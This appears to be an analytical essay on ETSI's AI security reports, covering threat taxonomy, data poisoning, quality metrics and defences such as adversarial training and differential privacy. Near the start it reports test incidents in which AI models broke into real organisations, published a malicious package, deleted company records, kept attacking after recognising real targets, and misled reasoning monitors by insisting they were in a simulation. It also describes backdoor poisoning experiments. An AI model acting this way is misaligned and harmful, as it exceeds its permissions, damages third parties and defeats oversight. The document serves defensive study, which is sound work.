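The group uses a potato to illustrate the difference between narrow and general AI. A narrow system may classify the potato as a tuber but be unable to connect it with food. A general system can do both, and can find out that people also use potatoes for printing. In the 2025 definitions, narrow AI applies intelligence to "only one context", such as speech recognition, while general AI applies it to any intellectual task at a human level.

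Events in 2026 make the restriction to narrow AI hard to defend. In September Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and gave it access.

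In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an email address, which required a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

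The model wrote software, looked for money, opened accounts and broke into a database, working out most of the steps along the way, so this was not a "pre-defined" task in a single context. Such a model clearly exceeds ETSI's definition of narrow AI, though whether it meets the definition of general AI is debatable. The two definitions leave a wide gap between them, and the most important current systems are already beyond the narrow one. The group could reasonably have overlooked this in 2022, but the committee had less excuse when it repeated the sentence in March 2025.

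The ontology had already described one feature of the incident, an AI threat agent that observes the result of an attack and changes its approach. Mythos 5 got its email address in roughly this way.

### An attack that nobody ordered

AI "in lieu of" a human attacker still describes many cases well, in which somebody wants the attack and AI does some or all of the work. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud and other purposes.

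The test incidents are different because nobody wanted to attack those organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted some of the company's records. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

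Whether these incidents were accidents matters for the ontology. When Anthropic first disclosed three of them, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it regarded them as closer to operational failures. On that view, the bad network configuration was an ordinary weakness. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to complete a task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is to investigate independently.

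A separate case supports the later view. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain its actions.

The ontology can record each of these models as a threat agent, but TVRA cannot score them properly because it requires a motivation. ETSI advises that "If a threat is unmotivated no attack can be anticipated". Opus 4.7 had no prior interest in the company it attacked, so an analyst might have scored its motivation as very low. The 2025 rule for automated attacks would make the score very high, but ETSI justifies that rule by saying that the software's sole purpose is to attack the system, which is untrue of a general-purpose model. For a highly capable model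 and an attack of moderate difficulty, changing the motivation from very low to very high raises the likelihood from 1 to 3.

The current edition of TVRA comes closer to covering these cases than the ontology does. In a note, ETSI accepts that an AI system might be both the "threat source", which wants the breach, and the "threat actor", which carries it out. The note refers readers to a one-paragraph annex, which advises analysts to allow for changes in an AI system's behaviour but does not discuss AI as a source of threats.

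It may be better to score such systems by testing them repeatedly than by guessing at their motives. A developer can run a model through the same decision a hundred times, which a defender cannot do with a human attacker. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world, but such rates are still better evidence of likelihood than an analyst's choice between "curious" and "committed".

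The incidents also bear on AI's role as a countermeasure. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The group's ontology links a countermeasure to the asset it protects but has no relationship for a threat agent that misleads the countermeasure. The group does mention elsewhere that attackers can use AI to evade AI-based defences.

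### NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still uses a taxonomy. It published a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to reduce the harm and provides a glossary. Using several classifications avoids some of the limits of ETSI's single tree, since an analyst can place the same attack by both its stage and its goal.

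NIST's main categories largely match ETSI's three aims. Evasion corresponds to "do", poisoning to "learn", and breaches of privacy to "reveal". NIST adds abuse, which the ontology lacks. If someone gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules and write malware, the output is what that person wanted, so it is not "incorrect" in ETSI's sense. NIST's previous edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), already covered prompt injection and the security of AI agents. ETSI's revised ontology came out in the same month and mentions neither.

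ETSI's ontology has a wider scope than NIST's work because it includes AI as an attacker and as a defence, while NIST covers attacks on machine-learning systems. NIST is more useful to a company that wants to know how somebody might attack its chatbot. The ontology has a class for the harm a company's own AI agent could do to others, but it doesn't advise on how to prevent that harm.

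## The report on securing the data supply chain

The Problem Statement treats data poisoning as one attack among several. In August 2021 the group published a separate 23-page report on it, ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), numbered GR SAI 002. A data supply chain consists of everyone who handles data on its way to a model and everything they do to it. The group considers only manipulation and leaves out data theft as a traditional security problem, although it also promises to scope standards for the "integrity and confidentiality" of shared data.

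### From the camera to the model

An attacker can change the labels on training data, add samples, or alter existing samples, which requires full access to the data. The group also mentions a 2021 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who made models worse by changing only the order of the data. Order matters because a model adjusts its parameters after each small batch, so a long run of similar examples can shift the parameters in one direction.

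The table applies the group's account to the bank's face-recognition login.

| Step | Who handles the data | Likely alteration | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The outside supplier of photographs | Added samples | Assess the supplier's security; sign the raw data |
| Labelling and cleaning | The bank's staff or a contractor | Changed labels or images | Secure the workplace; sign a record of each processing step |
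| Storage | A cloud company | Changed labels or images | Restrict access; compare the data with signed values |
| Transfer | The supplier, the bank and the networks between them | Changed labels or images | Verify the signature on arrival |
| Training | The bank's engineers | Changed order | Sign the settings, random seeds and parameters |
| Feedback | Customers and the bank's operations staff | Added samples | Log inputs; retrain on trusted data |

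The group considers labelling and cleaning the stages that offer the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, because the people who do this work need access to the raw data. A contractor who works for several companies adds to the risk. Cloud storage gives the bank less control and sends its data over more networks, but the largest providers usually protect data better than a company could on its own.

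The group wants test data to be protected as strongly as training data. If someone mislabels photographs before engineers split them into training and test sets, both sets will contain the same kind of errors, and a poisoned model may pass its tests.

The group bases its account of how companies organise this work on a 2020 study of British data supply chains by the defence company Northrop Grumman. Most of the companies studied processed data in-house, and many combined their data with models trained by others. Readers cannot check these findings, because the study is not public.

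### What a signature proves

The group's main tool for protecting integrity is cryptography. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single pixel of a photograph gives a completely different code, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find another file with the same code. An attacker who replaces the file could replace the code too, so the data's owner signs the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, recompute the code from the data and compare the two.

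Suppose a dishonest employee of the bank's supplier mislabels 100 photographs on Monday to plant the yellow-sticker backdoor. On Tuesday the supplier, unaware of this, hashes and signs the whole collection of 100,000 photographs. If someone swaps a photograph on the way to the bank, the codes differ and the bank rejects the delivery. Otherwise the signature is valid, the codes match, and the bank accepts the 100 false labels, because the check detects only changes made after the supplier hashed the data.

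Signing data earlier leaves less time for undetected changes. A camera could sign each photograph as it takes it, which would expose later changes to the image. But an attacker could still hold a doctored picture in front of the lens. The group lists manipulating sensors among the ways to corrupt data.

If the supplier hashed a large collection as one file, the bank would have to process all of it to check one photograph. A hash tree avoids this. The supplier hashes each photograph, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code is left. It signs only that code. To check one photograph among 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20), the bank needs that photograph and 20 other codes.

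ETSI (2021) advises companies that want to protect the whole chain to sign the data, the exact processing steps, the model's design, the learning algorithm and its settings, the random seeds, the first and last parameter values, and the test results. Signing the seeds helps protect against reordering of the data. Training software commonly uses them to shuffle the data, so an auditor can use them to reproduce the order.

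An auditor who wants to verify all this has to repeat more or less the whole training process. Companies can save money by storing intermediate parameters and repeating only some steps, but the group warns that a strong attacker will then probably escape detection. For example, if an attacker tampers with one step out of 10,000 and the auditor repeats 100 at random, the auditor will miss it 99 times out of 100. The group suggests full verification for high-risk systems.

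### Keeping data apart and filtering it

The Problem Statement gives the example of several banks building a model together through federated learning. Each bank sends a central server only its changes to the shared model's parameters, which reduces the need to move data. ETSI considers this an advantage against poisoning because the model learns from more varied data and each attacker controls a smaller share of that data. But no bank can inspect another's photographs for poisoning, and the parameter changes can reveal information about the data used to compute them.

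The group also describes three ways to find bad data before training:

- **Outlier sanitisation.** Engineers train a separate model to recognise normal data and discard whatever differs too much. An attacker can get around this by submitting slightly odd samples over a long period, so that the filter's idea of normal gradually shifts.
- **Reject on negative impact.** Engineers measure whether adding certain samples makes the model significantly less accurate, and reject them if it does.
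- **Comparison by source.** Engineers group the data by origin, compare the groups, and discard everything from a source whose data look anomalous. This works only if somebody has recorded the data's provenance, meaning where they came from and who has handled them.

The group justifies this approach by claiming that poisoned samples must "lie outside of typical expected inputs" to have much effect. That is reasonable for attacks that make a model worse in general, but less convincing for backdoors, where the poisoned samples may look unusual only in one small detail. Rejection on negative impact is especially weak against backdoors, because a good backdoor doesn't make the model less accurate on ordinary photographs.

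The group leaves training methods that resist poisoning to its Mitigation Strategy Report.

### Few cases and no standard

ETSI found no published case in which an attack on a data supply chain had done substantial real-world harm. It added that such attacks are hard to detect, so the lack of reports does not prove there were none. The report's four case studies involve poisoned data that arrived by other routes.

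In 2008 researchers showed that poisoned training data could make an email spam filter unusable. The report also cites the 2016 chatbot from the Problem Statement as a case of poisoning through feedback, because it learned from its conversations with users. In another case, someone submitted many similar files to a website that scans for malware, apparently to get them classed as a known family of ransomware, though most of the files could not run. In the most worrying case, an experiment on a medical dataset used to set doses of an anticoagulant, a fairly small number of false records greatly changed the dose for more than half of the patients.

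The group found no law, policy or standard specifically about the security of AI data supply chains. It reviewed data protection law in the EU, the US, the UK, Russia, Japan, Australia and China, but these laws mainly protect privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to secure personal data without prescribing how. The group also suggested that attackers could misuse such laws. If many people demanded the erasure of their data at once, a model trained on the data might no longer be valid.

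The group also promised to review initiatives for data-sharing protocols, but its passage on data exchange is two sentences long and names no protocol. The closest thing to a protocol in the report is federated learning, which the group calls a special means of data exchange.

The report concludes that a standard for AI data supply chains would probably be worthwhile, but that it should not prescribe specific techniques because these change too fast. It instead proposes five general principles: checking hashes, retraining on trusted data, following good security practice such as giving people only the access they need, keeping logs at every stage, and assessing data and models like any other component from a supplier.

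Others have since begun to fill the gap. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies issued joint guidance that covers the data supply chain and poisoned data and recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking, among other measures (NSA, 2025). ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft international standard on data provenance numbered 5181, was open for public comment in Germany until February 2026. ETSI's own *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the forerunner of EN 304 223, includes the documentation of data, models and prompts among its principles.

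### 250 documents

The group cited a 2017 experiment in which very few poisoned samples caused a model to misclassify images. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of a language model's training data. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned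 documents into each training set. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

The researchers tried to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and took an increase of 50 after the trigger to indicate a working backdoor.

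The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models were not protected by being trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors with 0.1% of the text, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

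Souly and colleagues got similar results with other backdoors. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success.

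In these experiments, the researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a commercial model. Developers train a language model further after this first stage to make it helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor would survive that training, or test models above 13 billion parameters. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, which gives some support to the group's advice to retrain on trusted data.

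### Proportions and provenance

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a developer cannot rely on keeping that share low. Suppose an auditor inspects a random sample of 10,000 documents from the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and the chance that the sample contained at least one of the 250 would be 1.6%. The auditor would have to read about 430,000 documents to have an even chance of finding one. Adding more clean data does not help much either. This weakens one of the group's arguments for federated learning, though the researchers did not test that method.

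Filters that examine every document are more promising. A filter for random text would easily find the gibberish in this study, which is consistent with the group's claim about unusual inputs. But Wassim Bouaziz and fellow researchers, whose work Souly and colleagues mention, taught a model a secret response to a prompt without including either in the training text, so a developer who searched the text for the unwanted behaviour would not find it.

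Provenance records also do little to reveal an attack that nobody knows about yet. If an attacker put one poisoned page on each of 250 websites, no single source would look anomalous, and even a complete and correct record of where each page came from would give the developer no reason to suspect it. The records become much more useful once someone finds a poisoned page, because the developer can then look for other pages from the same source or author and work out which models were trained on them. Signed hashes also prove that the archived pages are the ones used in training.

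### The 2025 edition

The committee reissued the report in January 2025 as a Technical Report, TR 104 048. Its chair, Scott Cadzow, listed the report among the committee's publications in a presentation (Cadzow, 2025, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*). ETSI added an opening sentence to the scope, explaining that the document addresses security problems arising from data supply chains in AI development. The rest of the scope is almost word for word the same as in 2021, including the promised review of data-sharing protocols and the exclusion of data theft. The new edition came out nine months before the study of the 250 documents.

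### Eighteen metrics for data quality

In its 2021 report, the group argued that techniques for assessing data quality are "applicable to security assurance too". ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (TR 104 180), dated May 2026, now provides a set of such techniques. A different body, the Technical Committee Data Solutions (TC DATA), produced it. TC DATA names the AI security committee as a partner but cites none of its reports. The press reported on the document in September.

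Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, sorts the 18 metrics into four groups. One group measures basic quality, such as whether the data are complete, accurate and free of duplicates. The other three measure whether people can use the data and trace their origin, whether the data are fair to different groups of people, and whether they protect privacy. TC DATA defines the metrics and gives formulas for nearly all of them. A research team also built an open-source tool that, according to ETSI, can score any dataset.

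The metric called "integrity" is the most relevant to poisoning. TC DATA defines integrity partly as freedom from "unauthorized changes", but calculates it like this:

Integrity score = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) ÷ 3 × 100%

Completeness is the share of values that are present, accuracy here is the share in a valid range or format, and consistency is the share of records that obey rules such as having no duplicates. In one example, missing entries, a customer aged 150, malformed email addresses and a duplicate lower the score for a set of ten customer records to 91%. The formula does not include a hash, signature or other test of whether anyone has changed the data.

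The bank's 100,000 photographs could score 100% despite their 100 false labels, because every photograph has a label, every label is a valid customer number, and no record breaks a rule. An attacker has good reason to make sure poisoned data meets these conditions.

The label quality metric could do better, because it compares labels with a "gold standard" that experts have checked. If experts checked all the photographs, they would find the false labels. But the score would still be 99.9%, which most companies would consider excellent, and someone would have to notice a pattern in the remaining 0.1%. In practice experts usually check much less. When TC DATA tested the metric on US census data, it checked only the 153 of 32,561 records with capital gains above $50,000. All of them had the high-income label, so it gave a score of 100%, which would have been the same if an attacker had changed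 any of the other labels.

Lineage and traceability, two further metrics, measure how much of the data has a documented history. That history would help a developer trace poisoned data after discovering it, but a well-documented source can still supply poisoned data. The uniqueness metric might reveal that an attacker inserted the same document many times.

The metrics are better at finding problems that affect much of a dataset than at finding a backdoor that needs only a few samples, which hardly changes an average. In the census data, about 11% of women were labelled as having a high income, compared with 31% of men. That is a ratio of 0.36, and TC DATA treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

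TC DATA recommends turning its definitions into a Technical Specification. If the integrity formula stays as it is, a company could follow the specification and report perfect integrity for deliberately poisoned data.

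## The Mitigation Strategy Report

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), numbered GR SAI 005, surveys defences against the attacks in the Problem Statement. The group published it five months before the data report of August 2021, which leaves training methods that resist poisoning to this earlier report. It covers deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In 31 pages it cites 96 sources and describes dozens of methods, most of them in a few lines and without formulas.

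The group had planned a more directive report. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the project aimed to produce "guidelines", and the drafters added a gap analysis in October 2020. The published report is described in its own text as a "technical survey" and has no gap analysis. It lists defences without ranking them, so it doesn't help a bank's engineers decide which to install first.

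### Sorting the defences

The group sorts attacks by when they happen. "Training attacks" (poisoning and backdoors) happen while developers are building a model, and "inference attacks" (evasion, "model stealing" and "data extraction") happen once it is in use. Model stealing covers model extraction and the direct theft of parameters from a device. Data extraction covers model inversion and membership inference.

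The group divides defences into "model enhancement" mitigations, which change parts of the model such as its parameters, and "model-agnostic" mitigations, which leave the model unchanged and usually act on its inputs or outputs.

| Attack | Model enhancement | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Better data, removal of bad samples, blocking poison during training | Combining several models' outputs |
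| Backdoor | Better data, removal of bad samples, finding triggers in the data, repairing the model | Finding or disabling triggers in inputs, testing the model for backdoors |
| Evasion | Preprocessing data, hardening the model, measuring its robustness | Detecting or cleaning crafted inputs, combining models |
| Model stealing | Watermarks | Query limits, detection, vaguer outputs, fingerprints |
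| Data extraction | Private data representations, private training | Query limits, vaguer scores |

This sorting should help an operator who cannot change a model already in service. For that case, however, the group writes that "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible". This is backwards, because those mitigations change the model, and an operator who believed it would look in the wrong column.

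### Removing poisoned data

The data report mentions rejecting samples that make a model less accurate. The Mitigation Strategy Report explains how much training this takes. To judge each sample separately, engineers train the model with it and without it. For the bank's 100,000 photographs, they would need one training run on the full set and 100,000 more that each leave out one photograph. If they instead judge the photographs by source, and there are 50 sources, they need only 51 runs. ETSI notes that this also gives better results, because samples from the same source tend to be poisoned together.

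Gradient shaping is a defence that requires less computation and works during training. For each example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter. Poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients that point in unusual directions, so engineers cap the size of every gradient. This takes almost no extra time and requires no information about the data's origin. The group calls the results promising but says strong attacks still succeed.

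The group also claims that poisoning is easy to detect in testing if the model is rarely updated, its inputs don't change much over time, and the test set is large and representative. It advises engineers to measure accuracy for each class separately, since an attack on one class hardly affects the overall figure. But the test set may be poisoned too, as the data report later pointed out.

### Finding the yellow sticker

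A defence called STRIP checks incoming pictures for backdoor triggers, such as the yellow sticker. It relies on a trigger still working when the rest of the picture changes.

In simplified form, the bank blends each login picture with 100 other faces, runs the model on all 100 blends, and measures how mixed the results are by calculating their entropy. For a yes-or-no result, entropy ranges from 0 bits if all the results agree to 1 bit if they split evenly. If a real customer's picture is accepted in 40 of the 100 blends, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If a stranger with the sticker is accepted in 99, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and the bank should refuse the login. The bank doesn't need to know the model's parameters, but it has to run the model 100 extra times per login. The method assumes that the trigger still works after blending. The group warns that this is not always true, and the method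 would miss a trigger that blending spoils.

Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors by examining the model instead of the pictures. For each possible output, engineers compute the smallest change that would make any input produce it. In a model that unlocks accounts from pictures, for example, if most accounts need a patch of about 400 pixels to open for everyone but one needs only 12, that account probably has a backdoor. Engineers then retrain the model on clean data to remove the backdoor.

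This method would probably miss the bank's backdoor. It compares each trigger's size with the median across all outputs. Because the sticker opens every account, all the triggers would be equally small and none would stand out.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one of the most prominent defences against evasion. Engineers craft inputs that fool the model, label them correctly, and train the model on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as follows:

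min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. E is the average over all pictures. The attacker picks the δ that maximizes the loss, and the developer picks the θ that minimizes the average of this worst-case loss.

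Suppose the bank compares two models on one stranger, whose correct score is 0, and one customer, whose correct score is 1. The loss is the distance from the correct score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's score, unaltered | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Stranger's score, worst change | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Customer's score, unaltered | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Customer's score, worst change | 0.60 | 0.75 |
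| Average loss, unaltered | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Average loss, worst change | 0.675 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training favours model A, which has the lower loss on unaltered pictures, while adversarial training favours model B because no allowed change gets the stranger past the threshold of 0.9.

Engineers usually cannot calculate the worst change exactly, so they search for it with projected gradient descent. They start from a random allowed change, compute how each pixel affects the loss, adjust every pixel slightly to raise the loss, cut back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. With ten steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

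Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, which suggests that similar methods would not find much worse changes, though it doesn't prove that none exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of small colour photographs from the standard CIFAR10 set. They also found that a robust model has to be considerably larger than an ordinary one.

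Any guarantee covers only changes in S. Patterned spectacles greatly alter a small part of the picture, so a model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still accept a thief who wears them. The group acknowledges the general problem that the usual ways of measuring a change do not match human perception very well.

It also describes defences that don't change the model. One adds random noise to each incoming picture. A crafted picture often stops working when it is altered slightly, so a little noise may restore the correct result, and a result that changes is suspicious. STRIP, by contrast, treats a result as suspicious if it does *not* change. A bank that uses both checks has to tune them so that neither rejects honest customers. The group notes that how defences interfere with one another is still being researched.

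### Detecting a copied model

The simplest defence against model extraction is to limit the number of queries per customer. PRADA, a more selective method, records each user's queries and measures how much they differ. The differences roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary users, but often do not when the queries are designed to copy a model. If PRADA flags a user, the model's operator can block them or return less precise answers. PRADA detected all the earlier extraction attacks its developers tested, with no false alarms, but an attacker can evade it by imitating an ordinary user's query pattern.

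The bank can also return less information, for example by rounding a score of 0.8731 to 0.87. According to ETSI, rounding protects decision trees but not some other kinds of model.

A watermark helps the bank prove a theft afterwards. The developers add some unusual pictures to the training data with labels they have chosen in advance. If a competitor's model gives the same odd answers to those pictures, it is probably a copy. Technically, the watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants. It doesn't prevent copying, and the bank will never find a copy that the thief keeps private. Fingerprinting doesn't alter the model. The bank looks for inputs near the boundary between two answers, where unrelated models tend to disagree, and checks whether the suspected copy gives the same answers as the bank's model.

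### Differential privacy

An attacker who wants to know whether a customer's photograph was in the training data looks for some effect of that photograph on the model. Differential privacy limits this effect mathematically. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use this definition:

Pr[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ O] + δ

M is a randomized training procedure, so the same data can produce different models. The training sets d and d′ differ in a single entry, such as one photograph, and O is any set of possible results. ε limits how much that entry can change the probability of a result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The small number δ (unrelated to the change δ above) allows for a slight chance that the limit fails.

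For example, suppose that training without a particular photograph has a 10% chance of producing a model with some telltale property. If ε is 1.26 and δ is 0.00001, including the photograph can raise this chance to at most about 35%, because e^1.26 is about 3.5. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 11%.

To meet the definition, Abadi and colleagues changed the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent. Each step of their version, DP-SGD, works like this:

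1. Pick a random sample of the training data and compute a gradient for each example.
2. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a limit C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the intended sample size.
4. Adjust the parameters accordingly, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

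Shortening the gradients limits the influence of any one photograph, and the noise hides what influence remains. Gradient shaping uses a similar cap on gradient length, but a cap without noise does not guarantee privacy.

The running total depends on the accounting method. In one of the paper's examples, each of 10,000 steps uses about 1% of the data, and the noise has a standard deviation of four times C. The best earlier method gave an ε of about 9.34, which would allow a probability to grow more than 11,000-fold. Abadi and colleagues proved that the true figure for the same training was at most about 1.26.

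A bank should check what the guarantee counts as one entry. If each customer supplies five photographs and the guarantee covers a single photograph, the limit for each customer is five times as high. An ε of 1.26 becomes 6.3, which allows a probability to grow more than 500-fold.

DP-SGD also makes models less accurate. Abadi and colleagues called the loss manageable, but ETSI reports a "significant" loss of accuracy for large models with complex data. Differential privacy does little to prevent model extraction, as a textbook from eCampusOntario points out, because an attacker can copy a model's behavior without learning about anyone in its training data.

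Another method, PATE, splits the training data among many "teacher" models. The teachers vote on the answers that a "student" model learns from, and developers release only the student. If each photograph goes to only one of 100 teachers, it can change at most one vote in 100, and noise added to the count hides that vote. For a model already in service, MemGuard adds noise to the scores the model returns. This noise is designed to mislead the program an attacker uses to recognise training data, so it uses evasion as a defence.

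### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get past it. In its introduction to evasion, the group writes that researchers propose and break defences "at high speed", and that adaptive attackers easily defeat most defences supported only by experiments. Defences derived from mathematical proofs are more resistant, but only against attackers who stay within the proof's assumptions.

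The group argues that a defence that can be broken may still be good enough for some uses, because an adaptive attack takes more effort and so is less likely. This is reasonable for a shop's product recommender, but much less reassuring for a bank, where a successful attack pays well. AI tools also now reduce the effort, as in the scoring of the spectacles attack above.

The group doesn't apply its own warning consistently. It calls two image transformations proposed by Chuan Guo and colleagues "effective", and reports that a statistical test by Kevin Roth and colleagues succeeded in detecting crafted pictures. Other researchers had broken both defences before the group published its report, in studies from 2018 and 2020. The group cites these studies elsewhere in the same chapter, but doesn't mention in its entries for the two defences that they had been broken.

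Coverage of other attacks is also patchy. The group notes that pruning, which removes a network's less important parts, works against backdoors when the attacker doesn't expect it, and that strong adaptive attackers can erase some fingerprints. For many other methods, it gives only the developers' own results. In the report's conclusion, the group says that defences can become less effective over time, and that most come from academic research and rely on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

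### How the defences have fared

Adversarial training has improved, but attacks still often succeed. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10, compared with 46% in 2017. Ordinary models classify nearly all of the unaltered images correctly. NIST's taxonomy (2025) names three families of defence against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among the model's answers to many noisy copies of an input. All three reduce accuracy or add computing time. ETSI's group also covers all three, but its account of randomised smoothing omits the vote, on which the method's robustness guarantee depends.

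Defences for language models have a worse record. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and against requests designed to make a model break its rules. They adapted their attacks to each defence and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

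None of the twelve defences is in the group's report, and they protect a different kind of model. But the earlier studies had found the same gap between developers' results and those from adaptive attacks in image classifiers. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. A company whose AI assistant reads email should assume that some attacks will succeed, and restrict what the assistant can do when they do.

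Against backdoors, one of the repairs in the group's survey is retraining, which worked only slowly in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Differential privacy is different because its guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows or tries. However, the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD still often causes a significant loss of performance. The results also depend heavily on settings such as the gradient limit, the amount of noise and the number of examples per step, so developers may need many attempts to find a good combination.

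### The 2024 edition

The committee revised the report in July 2024. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), numbered TR 104 222, has the same chapters, table of defences and 96 references, none later than 2021. In the overview, the committee explained that model stealing violates a model's confidentiality while data extraction exploits its vulnerabilities. It added that the defences can serve to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control for attacks", but did not say which defence serves which purpose. It removed the drafting history and the disclaimer about the group's members, but kept the mistaken sentence about models that cannot be updated.

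Most of the defences in the survey are for models that sort inputs into classes, such as "customer" and "stranger". The overview mentions translation as an application of deep learning, but the committee did not add a chapter on language models, and the table has no row for prompt injection.

The committee dealt with some newer questions in separate reports. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (February 2024) discusses watermark removal, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (April 2024) has a section on differential privacy. The revised survey's references include neither, although both came out before it. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary on a software-quality website, the later European Standard does address prompt injection, and the committee planned a separate report on generative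 AI, TR 104 159.

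## The report on security testing of AI

Security testing took the longest of the projects that ETSI's group agreed at its first meeting in October 2019. The group never published its draft, SAI-003. The committee published the report as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), numbered TR 104 066. It describes how engineers can search for inputs that break a model, recognise a failure, and decide when they have searched enough.

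### Nearly three years late

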